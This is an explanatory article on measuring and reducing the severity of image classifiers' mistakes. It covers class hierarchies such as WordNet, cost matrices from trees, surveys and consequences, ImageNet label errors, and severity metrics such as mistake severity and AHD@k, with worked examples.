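# Making image classifiers' mistakes less costly and easier to understand

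## Why some classification mistakes matter more than others

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tree", "lamppost" or "person". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Researchers train them on many pictures with known labels, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers match those labels. They then usually report only the share of new pictures that the network labels correctly, which counts every wrong answer as equally bad. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of two errors that few people would consider equal. A driverless car that mistakes a lamppost for a tree has made a trivial error, while one that mistakes a person for a tree may kill someone. Researchers who study mistake severity accept that some errors will remain, and try to make them less harmful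 or at least easier for a person to understand.

### From scores to an answer

For each picture the network produces one number per class, a score (or logit) that can take any value. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each result by the total so that they add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

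Suppose the scores are 2 for "tree", 1 for "lamppost" and 0 for "person". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by the sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier answers "tree" because it has the highest probability. If the probabilities are right, this rule makes the fewest mistakes on average. But it ignores how serious each mistake would be, so the 9% chance that the car's camera image shows a person doesn't change the answer.

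The standard training loss, cross-entropy, also ignores which wrong classes the network favours. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. If the picture shows a beagle and the network gives "beagle" 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, whether the other 0.8 is all on "basset hound", all on "fire engine", or spread thinly over a thousand classes. The main criticism of deep classifiers in *Not all Mistakes are Equal* (Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues, 2020) is that training takes no account of the risk of a wrong decision. Each training step does push down a wrong class's score in proportion to the probability that class received, but "basset hound" at 0.8 gets the same push as "fire engine" at 0.8.

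Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures whose most probable class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and counts a picture as correct if the label appears anywhere among the five most probable classes. To see which mistakes a network makes, one needs a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Here is an invented one for 300 pictures:

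| True class | Predicted "tree" | Predicted "lamppost" | Predicted "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Lamppost | 8 | 91 | 1 |
| Person | 4 | 1 | 95 |

The diagonal shows the correct answers, 276 of 300, so top-1 accuracy is 92%. Most of the 24 errors are swaps between trees and lampposts. The network also mistook four people for trees, which lowers accuracy no more than any other four errors would.

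Real confusion matrices have a lot of structure. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research. They saw groups of classes in the confusion matrices, and found the same groups when they ordered the classes by WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The networks had not used that ordering in training. Ordinary training therefore already produces some tendency to confuse related classes, although cross-entropy does not reward it.

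Weighing the risks behind an answer also requires knowing whether the classifier's probabilities are accurate. A classifier is well calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with probability 0.8, about 80% are right, and likewise for other probabilities. To compute the usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If one bin has 600 answers with an average stated probability of 0.90 and 85% of them are right, while another has 400 answers with an average of 0.60 and 50% of them are right, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.10 and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The common form of ECE uses only the probability of the top class. A network can therefore have an ECE of zero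 even if the small probability it gives to "person", which matters most for driving cautiously, is badly wrong.

### Three meanings of a bad mistake

People who call a mistake bad may mean that the predicted label is far in meaning from the correct one, that the mistake surprises them, or that it does harm. These problems often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but a method that reduces one can leave the others unchanged.

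Distance in meaning is the easiest to measure. A class hierarchy is a tree that groups classes into broader and broader categories. The distance between two classes is the height in the tree of the narrowest category that contains both, known as the height of the lowest common ancestor, or LCA height. LCA height has become the usual stand-in for severity, partly because WordNet supplies a ready-made tree.

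Whether a mistake is surprising depends on the person who sees it. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, call a mistake explicable if a person finds it reasonable. Egregious mistakes, such as calling a dog an aeroplane, perplex people, and Olmo and colleagues worry that such mistakes make users lose trust in the system.

The harm a classification mistake causes depends on how a person or machine uses the answer. Sensoy and colleagues cite a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, when a car under automated control drove into a tractor-trailer and the car's driver died. They report that the manufacturer traced the accident to a vision system that had classified the white truck as bright sky. They add that the harm from a wrong classification can vary with the user and the context, so it cannot depend on the two classes alone.

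An example from Olmo and colleagues shows that a surprising mistake isn't always a harmful one. A standard network in their tests labelled a picture of a kangaroo "bottle". On an Australian road that could be dangerous, since there is little reason for a car to stop for a bottle. Someone who didn't know about the car might well find the label "boy" inexplicable, but it would be a better mistake for the driver because the car would still brake.

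Distance in meaning matches the driver's priorities here because a kangaroo and a boy are both mammals, but it doesn't always. In WordNet, a tree and a person both fall under "organism", whereas a lamppost is an artefact. Mistaking a person for a tree therefore counts as milder than mistaking a lamppost for a tree, although the first mistake is more dangerous when driving. LCA height is also symmetric, so mistaking a tree for a person, which at worst makes the car brake unnecessarily, scores the same as mistaking a person for a tree. A table that gives each pair of true and predicted classes its own penalty can record the difference, but someone has to fill it in.

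A mistake can also be unsurprising even when the predicted class is far from the label in a class tree. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) shows an ImageNet picture labelled "syringe" that a network classified as "hamster". The two classes are far apart in any sensible tree, but the animal in the picture is a chinchilla. ImageNet has no chinchilla class, so "hamster" is about as good an answer as the network could give.

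Some classification mistakes cause harm without putting anyone in physical danger. In 2015 Google Photos, a service that sorts people's pictures by content, labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Olmo and colleagues cite this as an example of an error that evokes an odious stereotype. No accuracy figure would have revealed the problem, because a handful of wrong labels among a great many pictures barely changes an average. A biological taxonomy would not have revealed it either, because humans and gorillas are close relatives and the mistake would count as mild, despite the harm to the people in the photographs. According to the headline of a news report by James Vincent, which Olmo and colleagues also cite, Google's remedy was to remove gorillas from its image-labelling technology, but a classifier without that label cannot identify real gorillas.

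### How ImageNet came to count every mistake alike

The organisers of the ImageNet competition initially measured how severe mistakes were, but later stopped. ImageNet holds more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories, all of them nouns from WordNet, so its classes already had a hierarchy. The 2012 competition used 1,000 of these classes, with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes three ways of scoring the entries: top-5 error, top-1 error and hierarchical error, which scored each wrong guess by the LCA height between the guess and the label. All three ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error because it was the simplest and the most suitable for the data.

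This was a sensible decision for a contest, whose purpose is to rank systems, but it is weaker evidence that severity carries no information of its own. Hierarchical error is averaged over all images, with right answers counted as zero, so with one guess per image it equals the error rate multiplied by the average height of the mistakes. For example, a network that Bertinetto and colleagues trained with plain cross-entropy on a large subset of ImageNet erred on 31.58% of images, and its mistakes had an average height of 6.97, so its hierarchical error was 2.20. If the average height hardly differs between systems, hierarchical error will rank them just as the error rate does. We would therefore expect identical rankings if no system's mistakes were getting milder.

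Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported only top-k figures for the 2012 result that opened the deep-learning era in image classification. This set the precedent for later work, according to Bertinetto and colleagues, and interest in hierarchical measures faded.

Bertinetto and colleagues compared well-known network architectures on ImageNet, measuring top-1 error separately from the LCA heights of the mistakes. Top-1 error had fallen sharply over the years, while the distribution of LCA heights among the remaining mistakes had changed very little. This means that newer networks made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes were about as far off as before. The researchers suspect this is at least partly because so few modern training methods use any information about how classes relate to each other, though the comparison of architectures does not test that hypothesis.

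### How many of the remaining mistakes are serious

A tree shows only how far apart two words are, so people have to look at the remaining mistakes to learn how bad they seem. Vasudevan and colleagues did this for two of the best networks of 2022. They used about 20,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, for which earlier researchers had recorded every valid label they could find. The first network, ViT-3B, has three billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. It made 676 apparent mistakes on these images, and a panel of five reviewed them all, discussing any they disagreed on.

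In 298 cases of apparent mistakes, the panel decided that the network was right, the picture was unclear, or the original label was wrong. The other 378 were real mistakes. The panel rated a mistake as major if a person who understands the class definitions would find it obviously incorrect, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. It rated a mistake as minor if the fault was subtler, such as calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees, when both are large white dogs. It rated 40.7% of the real mistakes as major, which is about 155 pictures, or fewer than one in a hundred of those tested.

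The second network, Greedy Soups, has a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%. It made 249 real mistakes, of which about 89 (35.7%) were major. The number of major mistakes clearly fell. Their share also fell, but chance could easily produce a drop of that size (p = 0.20), and the authors report no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major errors first. Two networks are a small sample. Still, the human judgments roughly match the tree measure's results from three years earlier, which also showed fewer mistakes but no clear sign that they were milder.

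Average accuracy is a poor guide to how serious a classifier's mistakes are. On 1,000 images that trained humans had also labelled, Greedy Soups reached 98.6% accuracy and the best human 97.4%, yet the network still makes mistakes that the human would find absurd. Vasudevan and colleagues gathered 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes, and tested many other networks on them. Most models, from AlexNet in 2012 through the later ResNets, got between 10 and 25 right, so years of rising accuracy had brought little improvement on these pictures. The best of the newest models got 42 right. Because the pictures were chosen for the mistakes strong models made on them, the set is better evidence of where such models fail than of how often.

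The panel also sorted the mistakes by kind. In 64.0% of ViT-3B's mistakes, the network confused two similar classes. In another 14.3%, the picture showed something that has no ImageNet class, like the chinchilla, and the network predicted a closely related class. Misleading context accounted for 13.8%, and unusual examples of a class for the remaining 7.9%. The panel's judgements match the WordNet tree only loosely. Confusions of similar classes made up 80.9% of the mistakes where the true and predicted classes share a parent, and still made up 54.3% where the two were three steps apart. The panel even counted a confusion between goblet and vase, which are four steps apart, as a confusion of similar classes.

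Reviewing mistakes by hand takes too long to repeat for hundreds of networks. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote a program to sort them and applied it to 962 models. The program first excludes answers that are correct because class definitions overlap or that name another object in the picture. It then checks the remaining mistakes against four explanations, from the mildest to the most serious: the true and predicted classes belong to the same one of 161 groups that an untrained person could mix up; the picture shows a near relative from outside ImageNet's list of classes; the picture is an example of its class that experts had marked as unusual; or the predicted class often appears alongside the true one. Any mistake that fits none of these explanations counts as a severe failure.

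On this measure, the share of severe failures among the errors falls as accuracy rises, and for man-made objects the fall becomes roughly three times as steep above about 80% top-1 accuracy. Models trained on more data also make less severe errors than others of the same accuracy. The apparent conflict with Bertinetto and colleagues may arise because the two studies count different things and cover different networks. Several of the strongest families in the newer set, such as Swin, ConvNeXt and EVA, appeared only after 2019. The program also tilts the result slightly, because it excuses an error as an "unusual example" only if ViT-3B or Greedy Soups got the same picture wrong. Weaker networks' errors on other unusual pictures are not excused in this way. The category is small, though, so it is unlikely to account for the whole trend.

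The program left 62 (16.4%) of the same 378 ViT-3B mistakes unexplained, whereas the human panel had rated 40.7% of them as major. The counts differ partly because a mistake can be easy to explain and still look absurd. For example, the panel rated it a major mistake when the network called a hammer a shovel. The most similar training pictures all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, which is probably how the network went wrong. The panel's count reflects how a mistake looks to an observer and the program's reflects how easily it can be explained, so neither measures harm in use.

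All of these figures also depend on ImageNet's labels, which newer work suggests are worse than most users assumed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images. They judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, and find more than one valid class in 33.3% of the images and no ImageNet class in 3.8%. Excluding that last group, the original label is wrong on 4,150 of 48,114 images, or 8.6%. EVA-02, the strongest network they tested, disagrees with the original labels on a similar share of those images, 8.7%, but these are mostly not the mislabelled ones. Scored against the new labels, EVA-02 is still wrong on 8.6%, and the paper's figures imply that about two thirds of those errors are on the 4,150 mislabelled images. Some of these images are simply difficult, but a network trained on ImageNet's labels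 may also have learned some of the original annotators' habits and so tend to repeat their errors.

The images that every network gets wrong are the most likely to have problems with their labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and found 1,892 validation images that all of them get wrong. Based on the labels of Volkov and colleagues, 61% of these images have a wrong label, and another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no network names a class that is present. Most of the 1,892 images are therefore examples of mistakes by the people who made the data set rather than of serious failures by the classifiers.

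Missing labels may affect the finding that mistakes have not become milder, because Bertinetto and colleagues measured severity against the original labels. Peychev and colleagues mention a picture labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. A network that answers "barn" is right, but on the WordNet tree it has made a grave mistake, confusing an animal with a building. They find that missing labels of this sort explain up to 60% of a model's apparent errors, and that the proportion rises as models improve. Many of these false mistakes will count as severe, so they could hide a real decline in severity. The size of this effect is unclear, and the panel's ratings, which excluded such cases, showed no significant improvement between the two networks it reviewed.

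## Deciding how bad each mistake is

A cost matrix assigns a number to every possible mistake to show how bad it is. It has the same layout as a confusion matrix, and the entry Cᵢⱼ is the cost of predicting class j when the true class is i. Correct answers have a cost of zero. With K classes, there are K(K − 1) other entries, and setting them all to 1 treats every mistake as equally bad. A classifier's total cost is the sum of the counts in its confusion matrix, each multiplied by the matching entry in the cost matrix. Only the ratios between entries matter when comparing classifiers, because doubling every cost doubles every total and leaves the ranking unchanged.

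### Taking costs from a class tree

The easiest way to decide how severe each mistake is would be to use an existing tree of categories. George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton made WordNet as a dictionary that programs could use, and *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes its design. WordNet groups words with a shared meaning into sets of synonyms and links each set to a broader one, so a sugar maple is a kind of maple and a maple is a kind of tree. Most nouns have only one parent, so the structure is close to a tree.

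A sense in WordNet can have more than one parent, so the hierarchy isn't quite a tree. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, a manual page for a widely used language toolkit, shows that "dog" has two parents, "canine" and "domestic animal". It also lists seven noun senses of "dog", including a scoundrel, a frankfurter and a fireplace fitting. ImageNet's classes are already tied to particular senses, but anyone starting from plain labels has to pick the right sense for each one. Resnik's (1995) *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* shows what can go wrong. His program found "tobacco" more similar to "horse" than to "alcohol", because "horse" is also slang for heroin.

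Bertinetto and colleagues had to prune WordNet before using it. For each class they kept the longest path to the root, then removed inner categories with only one child. This left a tree of height 13 with 608 classes. They also moved three classes by hand. In WordNet, traffic lights and traffic signs come under "sign", an abstract concept, so confusing a traffic light with almost any physical object would have counted as the worst possible mistake.

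Biological taxonomies need less repair. The 2019 edition of iNaturalist, a collection of volunteers' photographs of living things, comes with a complete tree of eight levels and 1,010 classes, which Bertinetto and colleagues used unchanged. But a taxonomy groups species by how closely they are related, which can be a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. The edible Caesar's mushroom and the deadly death cap both belong to the genus *Amanita*, so under a taxonomy, confusing them counts as the least serious kind of mistake.

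There are two common ways to use a tree to score how closely two classes are related. One is LCA height, the height of the classes' lowest common ancestor. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, measure a category's height as the number of steps on the longest path down to a leaf. The other is WordNet path similarity, which equals 1/(p + 1) for two classes whose shortest connecting path has p links, according to the documentation of Wn, a programming library for WordNet.

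Suppose "object" splits into "animal" and "vehicle". "Animal" contains "cat" and "dog", "dog" contains "beagle" and "basset hound", and "vehicle" contains "fire engine" and "bicycle". The heights are then 0 for the leaves, 1 for "dog" and "vehicle", 2 for "animal" and 3 for "object".

| Pair | Lowest common ancestor | LCA height | Links on shortest path | Path similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle, basset hound | Dog | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
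| Beagle, cat | Animal | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Cat, fire engine | Object | 3 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Beagle, fire engine | Object | 3 | 5 | 0.17 |

Path similarity is higher for milder mistakes, so it has to be reversed before it can serve as a penalty. The simplest way is to subtract it from one, which gives 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83. These penalties are much closer together than the LCA heights from the same tree, and this can change which classifier looks better. Suppose one classifier twice calls a beagle a basset hound, and another once calls a beagle a fire engine. The first does better by LCA height, with a total of 2 against 3, but worse by path penalty, with 1.33 against 0.83.

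Path similarity also depends on how finely the tree divides a subject. In the table, a beagle is further from a fire engine than a cat is, only because the tree splits dogs into breeds. The same thing happens in WordNet itself. NLTK gives a similarity of 0.2 for dog and cat, which are four links apart. The slides *An Investigation of Bounded Misclassification for Operational Security of Networks*, by Sengupta, Dudley and colleagues, give 0.111 for golden retriever and cat, which corresponds to eight links.

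Resnik objected to counting links mainly because they cover very unequal distances. In WordNet, "rabbit ears" is one link from "television antenna", and "phytoplankton" is one link from "living thing". He proposed measuring how informative the shared category is instead. If a word drawn from ordinary text falls in a category with probability p, the category's information content is −log p. A rare, specific category such as "coin" therefore counts for more than a broad one such as "object". He tested both methods on 28 pairs of nouns that students had rated for similarity. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with link counting, 0.79 with information content, and 0.90 with the ratings of people who repeated the task.

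That test was small and used words, not pictures. Bertinetto and colleagues also tried a distance based on information content instead of LCA height, and it made no meaningful difference. LCA height, the simpler measure, may therefore be good enough for comparing classifiers. But Deng and colleagues point out that it works like a logarithmic scale, since one step up can more than double the number of classes below. Using the heights directly as severity scores assumes that a mistake at height 6 is twice as bad as one at height 3, and nothing in the tree supports that. Deng and colleagues also found oddities, such as tuna the fish and tuna the food being far apart in the tree because one falls under "fish" and the other under "food".

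### Asking people

People can supply judgements that no dictionary contains, but they have to be paid. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked people to label, one at a time, the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each participant saw 200 pictures, 20 from each class, and clicked one of ten labels for each picture. The researchers shuffled the labels' positions between participants and showed an obvious picture every 20 trials to check that participants were paying attention. They recruited 2,571 people and dropped 14 who scored below 75% on the obvious pictures. The other 2,557 made 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. At $1.50 per person, the pay came to about $3,900.

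Olmo and colleagues averaged these answers over all the images in each class to get a matrix. The matrix shows how often people confuse two classes when they look at a picture, which can differ from how reasonable they would find the mistake. Cars and trucks are less similar in this matrix than in one where people rated the two classes directly. Presumably people can usually tell a car from a truck but don't find it strange when a machine confuses them.

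Peterson and colleagues chose small pictures partly because people make so few errors on sharp photographs that a modest number of answers reveals little. With sharp pictures, nearly all the entries for mistakes would be close to zero, and the matrix would hardly distinguish a cat called a dog from a cat called a truck. Labels for single images also capture variation within a class, which is lost when they are averaged by class. A clear side view of a horse and a blurred brown shape may both have the label "horse", but mistaking the second for a deer is easier to forgive.

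Olmo and colleagues also asked people about pairs of classes. They recruited 50 workers with good reputations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $2 each for about ten minutes' work. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, workers saw a grid of 36 sample pictures and rated how reasonable it would be to mistake that class for each of the other nine, from 0 (highly unreasonable) to 4 (highly reasonable). Each class had its own question, so workers could rate mistaking a cat for a dog differently from mistaking a dog for a cat. The researchers added two questions with trivial answers to catch scripts and random clicking, and averaged the scores across workers.

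The size of this survey is unclear. Fifty workers giving nine scores on each of ten questions would produce 4,500 scores, but Olmo and colleagues list only 460 additional human labels, a figure they repeat on a poster without explaining it. They may have counted each question as one label and dropped four workers who failed the filter questions, since 46 × 10 = 460, but this is a guess. Using 460 labels instead of 511,400 is a saving of more than a thousandfold, but counting individual scores makes it closer to a hundredfold. The saving in pay is roughly fortyfold, about $100 against $3,900, and this is probably the fairest comparison.

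Surveys of class pairs quickly become long as the number of classes grows. Olmo and colleagues count 4,950 pairs for 100 classes, which assumes that mistaking class A for class B is as bad as mistaking B for A. Rating both directions doubles the number to 9,900. Their survey had 90 ratings, and the last column of this table shows how many sessions of that length it would take to rate every entry once.

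| Classes | Pairs, ignoring direction | Entries to fill | Sessions for one rating each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999,000 | 11,100 |

At the same pay, getting 50 ratings for every entry would cost $11,000 for 100 classes and about $1.1 million for 1,000. Olmo and colleagues suggest showing each worker only some of the possible wrong answers, which keeps sessions manageable but requires more workers. In their experiments with 100 and 1,000 classes, they used WordNet instead. A cheaper compromise might be to fill the matrix from a tree and pay people to correct only the entries that look wrong or matter most.

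### Working out costs from consequences

The harm a mistake does depends on what happens after the classifier gives its answer, so neither a tree nor a survey of what seems reasonable measures that harm. As in the kangaroo example, a mistake does no harm if the driverless car still takes the right action.

This can be written as a formula. Let a(j) be the action that the system takes after predicting class j, and L(i, a) the loss from taking action a when the true class is i. The cost of a mistake is the loss from the action taken, minus the loss from the action that the correct label would have led to:

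Cᵢⱼ = L(i, a(j)) − L(i, a(i))

Suppose a car brakes for people and drives past trees and lampposts. Let an unnecessary stop cost 1 and failing to brake for a person cost 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they lead to a complete matrix:

| True class | Predicted "tree" | Predicted "lamppost" | Predicted "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamppost | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

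Of the 24 mistakes in the earlier confusion matrix for these classes, 17 were swaps between trees and lampposts, which now cost nothing. Two were false alarms, which cost 2 in total. In the other five, the classifier missed a person, and these account for 5,000 of the total cost of 5,002.

The penalty here for mistaking a person for a tree is a thousand times the penalty for mistaking a tree for a person. Distances in a class hierarchy are symmetric, so they cannot express this difference. Deng and colleagues build an asymmetric penalty from a hierarchy, but only by allowing broad categories as labels. If the label is "sailboat" and the classifier answers "catamaran", which is a kind of sailboat, there is no penalty. If the label is "catamaran" and the classifier answers "sailboat", there is a penalty for the lost detail. Between two classes at the bottom of the hierarchy, their penalty is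 the same in both directions.

Trees also can't properly represent costs that grow with the difference between two numbers. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a machine reading handwritten cheques. Misreading a 2 as a 1 or a 3 is better than misreading it as a 9, so the cost should grow with the difference between the digits. The distance from 1 to 3 should then be larger than the distance from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3. But among any three leaves of a tree, the two largest pairwise LCA heights are always equal, so no tree can represent even these three digits properly. A matrix with one cost for each pair of classes is also a simplification, because the cost of misreading a digit depends on its position. Reading a 2 as a 3 costs one dollar in the last place before the decimal point and a thousand dollars three places further left.

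When costs are based on consequences, the number of estimates people must make grows more slowly with the number of classes than it does with surveys. With 100 classes and three possible actions, someone has to estimate at most 300 losses, and the formula uses them to calculate all 9,900 costs. This works only if the label alone determines the action, whereas a real car would also consider where the object is and how fast it is moving. The estimates are also harder to make, because they require comparing very different harms on one scale, such as a delayed passenger and an injured pedestrian, or an unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer. Olmo and colleagues consider three methods and conclude that asking people about pairs of classes is the only suitable one when costs depend on the task. Those people would need to understand the task, though. Crowd workers can judge whether a mistake seems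 reasonable, but most couldn't estimate how harmful a missed cancer is.

### Checks to make before training

A few simple checks can show whether a matrix is worth using before anyone trains a network on it. If experts set the costs, several of them should fill in the same entries independently. Resnik's study of word similarity shows one way to compare their answers. Each of his ten raters had an average correlation of about 0.90 with the others, and the group's mean ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with those of 38 earlier raters. The average of a small group was therefore quite reproducible, but these raters were judging whether nouns had similar meanings, and experts may well differ more about harm. A high correlation can also hide an important disagreement. Two experts could rank every mistake in the same order even if one thinks missing a person is as bad as 10 false alarms and the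 other thinks it is as bad as 10,000.

It also helps to know whether classes that are close in the tree look alike. The groups that Alsallakh and colleagues saw in confusion matrices suggest that they often do, but the match is loose. When Deng and colleagues sorted the confusion matrix for 7,404 ImageNet classes by their order in WordNet, they saw similar blocks but also a lot of noise outside them. Their classifiers predate deep networks, but later work has also found a loose match. *Not just a matter of semantics*, a 2018 paper, compared five measures of semantic similarity with five of visual similarity and found that the two kinds of similarity are related. The visual measures agreed with each other less than the semantic ones did, so the answer depends partly on how one defines visual similarity.

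Some classes can differ greatly from the general pattern. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) compares each class's nearest neighbours in WordNet with its nearest neighbours according to a trained network. The two lists are similar for "Egyptian cat" but very different for "mushroom" and "red wine". Soccer balls and football helmets are close together according to the network but far apart in WordNet. Such a mismatch suggests that confusion between the two classes will be hard to remove through training, and Bertinetto and colleagues' experiments with shuffled trees also suggest this. The mismatch doesn't make the costs wrong, since a dangerous mistake is dangerous however natural it looks.

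The confusion matrix of an ordinary trained network helps with this check because it shows which serious mistakes the network makes. The severity of those mistakes needs the most careful estimates. A mistake whose cell is empty may still happen, though. If it never occurs in 1,000 pictures of a class, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which is too high if the mistake could cause a car to run someone over.

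Finally, one should vary the costs within a plausible range and check whether the conclusions hold. For example, the classifier above missed five people and raised two false alarms, while a more cautious one might miss three people and raise 60 false alarms. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed person costs c, the totals are 5c + 2 and 3c + 60, so the cautious classifier is better whenever c is above 29. It is therefore the better choice if the experts' estimates of c run from 100 to 10,000, even though they disagree widely. But if the estimates run from 10 to 100, the experts need to narrow them down before the matrix can be used to choose between the classifiers.

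## Measuring the severity of a classifier's mistakes

A tree or a cost matrix assigns a number to each possible mistake. A network tested on thousands of pictures makes many different mistakes, so researchers combine their numbers into an overall score. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can affect which of two networks looks better.

### Two common test sets

Many studies use two collections that Bertinetto and colleagues prepared. One of them, tieredImageNet-H, covers the 608 ImageNet classes in their pruned WordNet tree of height 13. Its pictures come from tieredImageNet, which other researchers made to test whether networks can learn new classes from a few examples. The training and test pictures in tieredImageNet show different classes, so Bertinetto and colleagues redistributed them so that both sets include every class.

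iNaturalist-19 is the 2019 edition of iNaturalist, with its eight-level tree of 1,010 species. The official test labels are not public, so Bertinetto and colleagues divided the labelled pictures at random, with 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, put the resulting test sets at about 15,000 pictures for tieredImageNet-H and 40,000 for iNaturalist-19. They list the heights of the trees as 12 and 7 because they leave out the root.

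Severity scores from different trees are not comparable. In Bertinetto and colleagues' tests, the average mistake of a plain cross-entropy network had a height of 2.43 on iNaturalist-19 and, as mentioned earlier, 6.97 on tieredImageNet-H. The tieredImageNet-H tree is taller, so its higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the network made worse mistakes on everyday objects than on species.

Even within one tree, some classes have no close relatives. In the small tree from the previous section, the mildest possible mistake for a picture of a beagle has height 1, but for a cat it has height 2. A test set with more cats would tend to raise the average severity even if the network were just as good. Sani and Anand make the same objection about unbalanced trees. The tree for tieredImageNet-H is unbalanced, while the one for iNaturalist-19 has every species at the same depth.

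### Four ways to add up mistakes

Let yᵢ be the true class of image i, ŷᵢ the predicted class, and h(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) their LCA height, which is zero for a correct answer. The mistake severity metric of Bertinetto and colleagues averages this height over only the M images that the network gets wrong:

Mistake severity = (1/M) Σ h(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The average hierarchical distance at 1, or AHD@1, divides the same total by the number of all test images, N:

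AHD@1 = (1/N) Σ h(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

This is the one-guess-per-image version of the hierarchical error that the ImageNet organisers dropped in 2012. It equals the error rate multiplied by the mistake severity.

AHD@k also takes into account the classes that the network ranked just below its answer. If ŷᵢⱼ is the j-th most probable class for image i, then:

AHD@k = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ h(yᵢ, ŷᵢⱼ), with j running from 1 to k

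*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driverless car that sees a pole. The ranking "pole, lamppost, tree" is better than "pole, person, building", although both have the right answer at the top. The difference matters only if the car's software considers more than the top answer.

The expected cost uses a cost matrix instead of a tree. Let πᵢ be the share of images that belong to class i, and P(j | i) the probability that the network answers j for such an image. For n future images:

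Total expected cost = n Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ P(j | i) Cᵢⱼ

One can estimate P(j | i) from the confusion matrix, but the class shares should come from the place where the classifier will be used. In the earlier driving example, a third of the 300 pictures showed people, and the mistakes cost 5,002 in total, or about 16.7 per picture. If only 2% of pictures from a real road show people, and the rest are evenly split between trees and lampposts, the same network's expected cost falls to about 1.01 per picture.

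If the costs are LCA heights and the class shares match the test set, the expected cost per image is AHD@1. *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, a 2025 paper on choosing answers to suit a given metric, also treats hierarchical metrics as cost functions. Choosing a metric therefore means choosing a set of costs, even if no one has considered what each mistake should cost.

### How extra mistakes can improve the score

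Karthik and colleagues showed that a network can improve its mistake severity by making more mistakes. Suppose three networks each classify 1,000 images, and their mistakes have the following heights:

| Network | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 | Height 5 | Mistakes | Total height | Mistake severity | AHD@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 300 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
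| B | 70 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 150 | 350 | 2.33 | 0.35 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 15 | 17 | 8 | 100 | 233 | 2.33 | 0.23 |

Network B makes all of A's mistakes and 50 more of height 1. It is worse than A, but its mistake severity is better because the extra mistakes lower the average. Network C makes as many mistakes as A, but milder ones. B and C have the same mistake severity, but AHD@1 correctly ranks C first and B last.

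Extra mistakes lower the average severity whenever they are milder than the existing average. Conversely, a network that learns to avoid some of its mildest mistakes will get a worse score for mistake severity.

This happens with real networks too. On iNaturalist-19, Karthik and colleagues compared networks trained with plain cross-entropy to networks trained on soft labels, which give some probability to related classes. In one setting, the soft-label network had 58.19% accuracy and an AHD@1 of 0.976, while the cross-entropy network had 59.62% and 0.960. Dividing each AHD@1 by the error rate gives a mistake severity of 2.33 for soft labels and 2.38 for cross-entropy. The soft-label network scores better on this measure, although it makes more mistakes and their total height is greater.

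To see what was behind such averages, Karthik and colleagues plotted histograms of the mistakes at each LCA height on both test sets, for soft labels and for hierarchical cross-entropy, a loss that weights the levels of the tree differently. As they increased the tree's influence, the networks made more mild mistakes, while the number of severe ones stayed roughly the same. On AHD@1, none of these severity-aware networks did significantly better than plain cross-entropy. Much of the apparent progress in mistake severity had come from networks behaving like B in the table.

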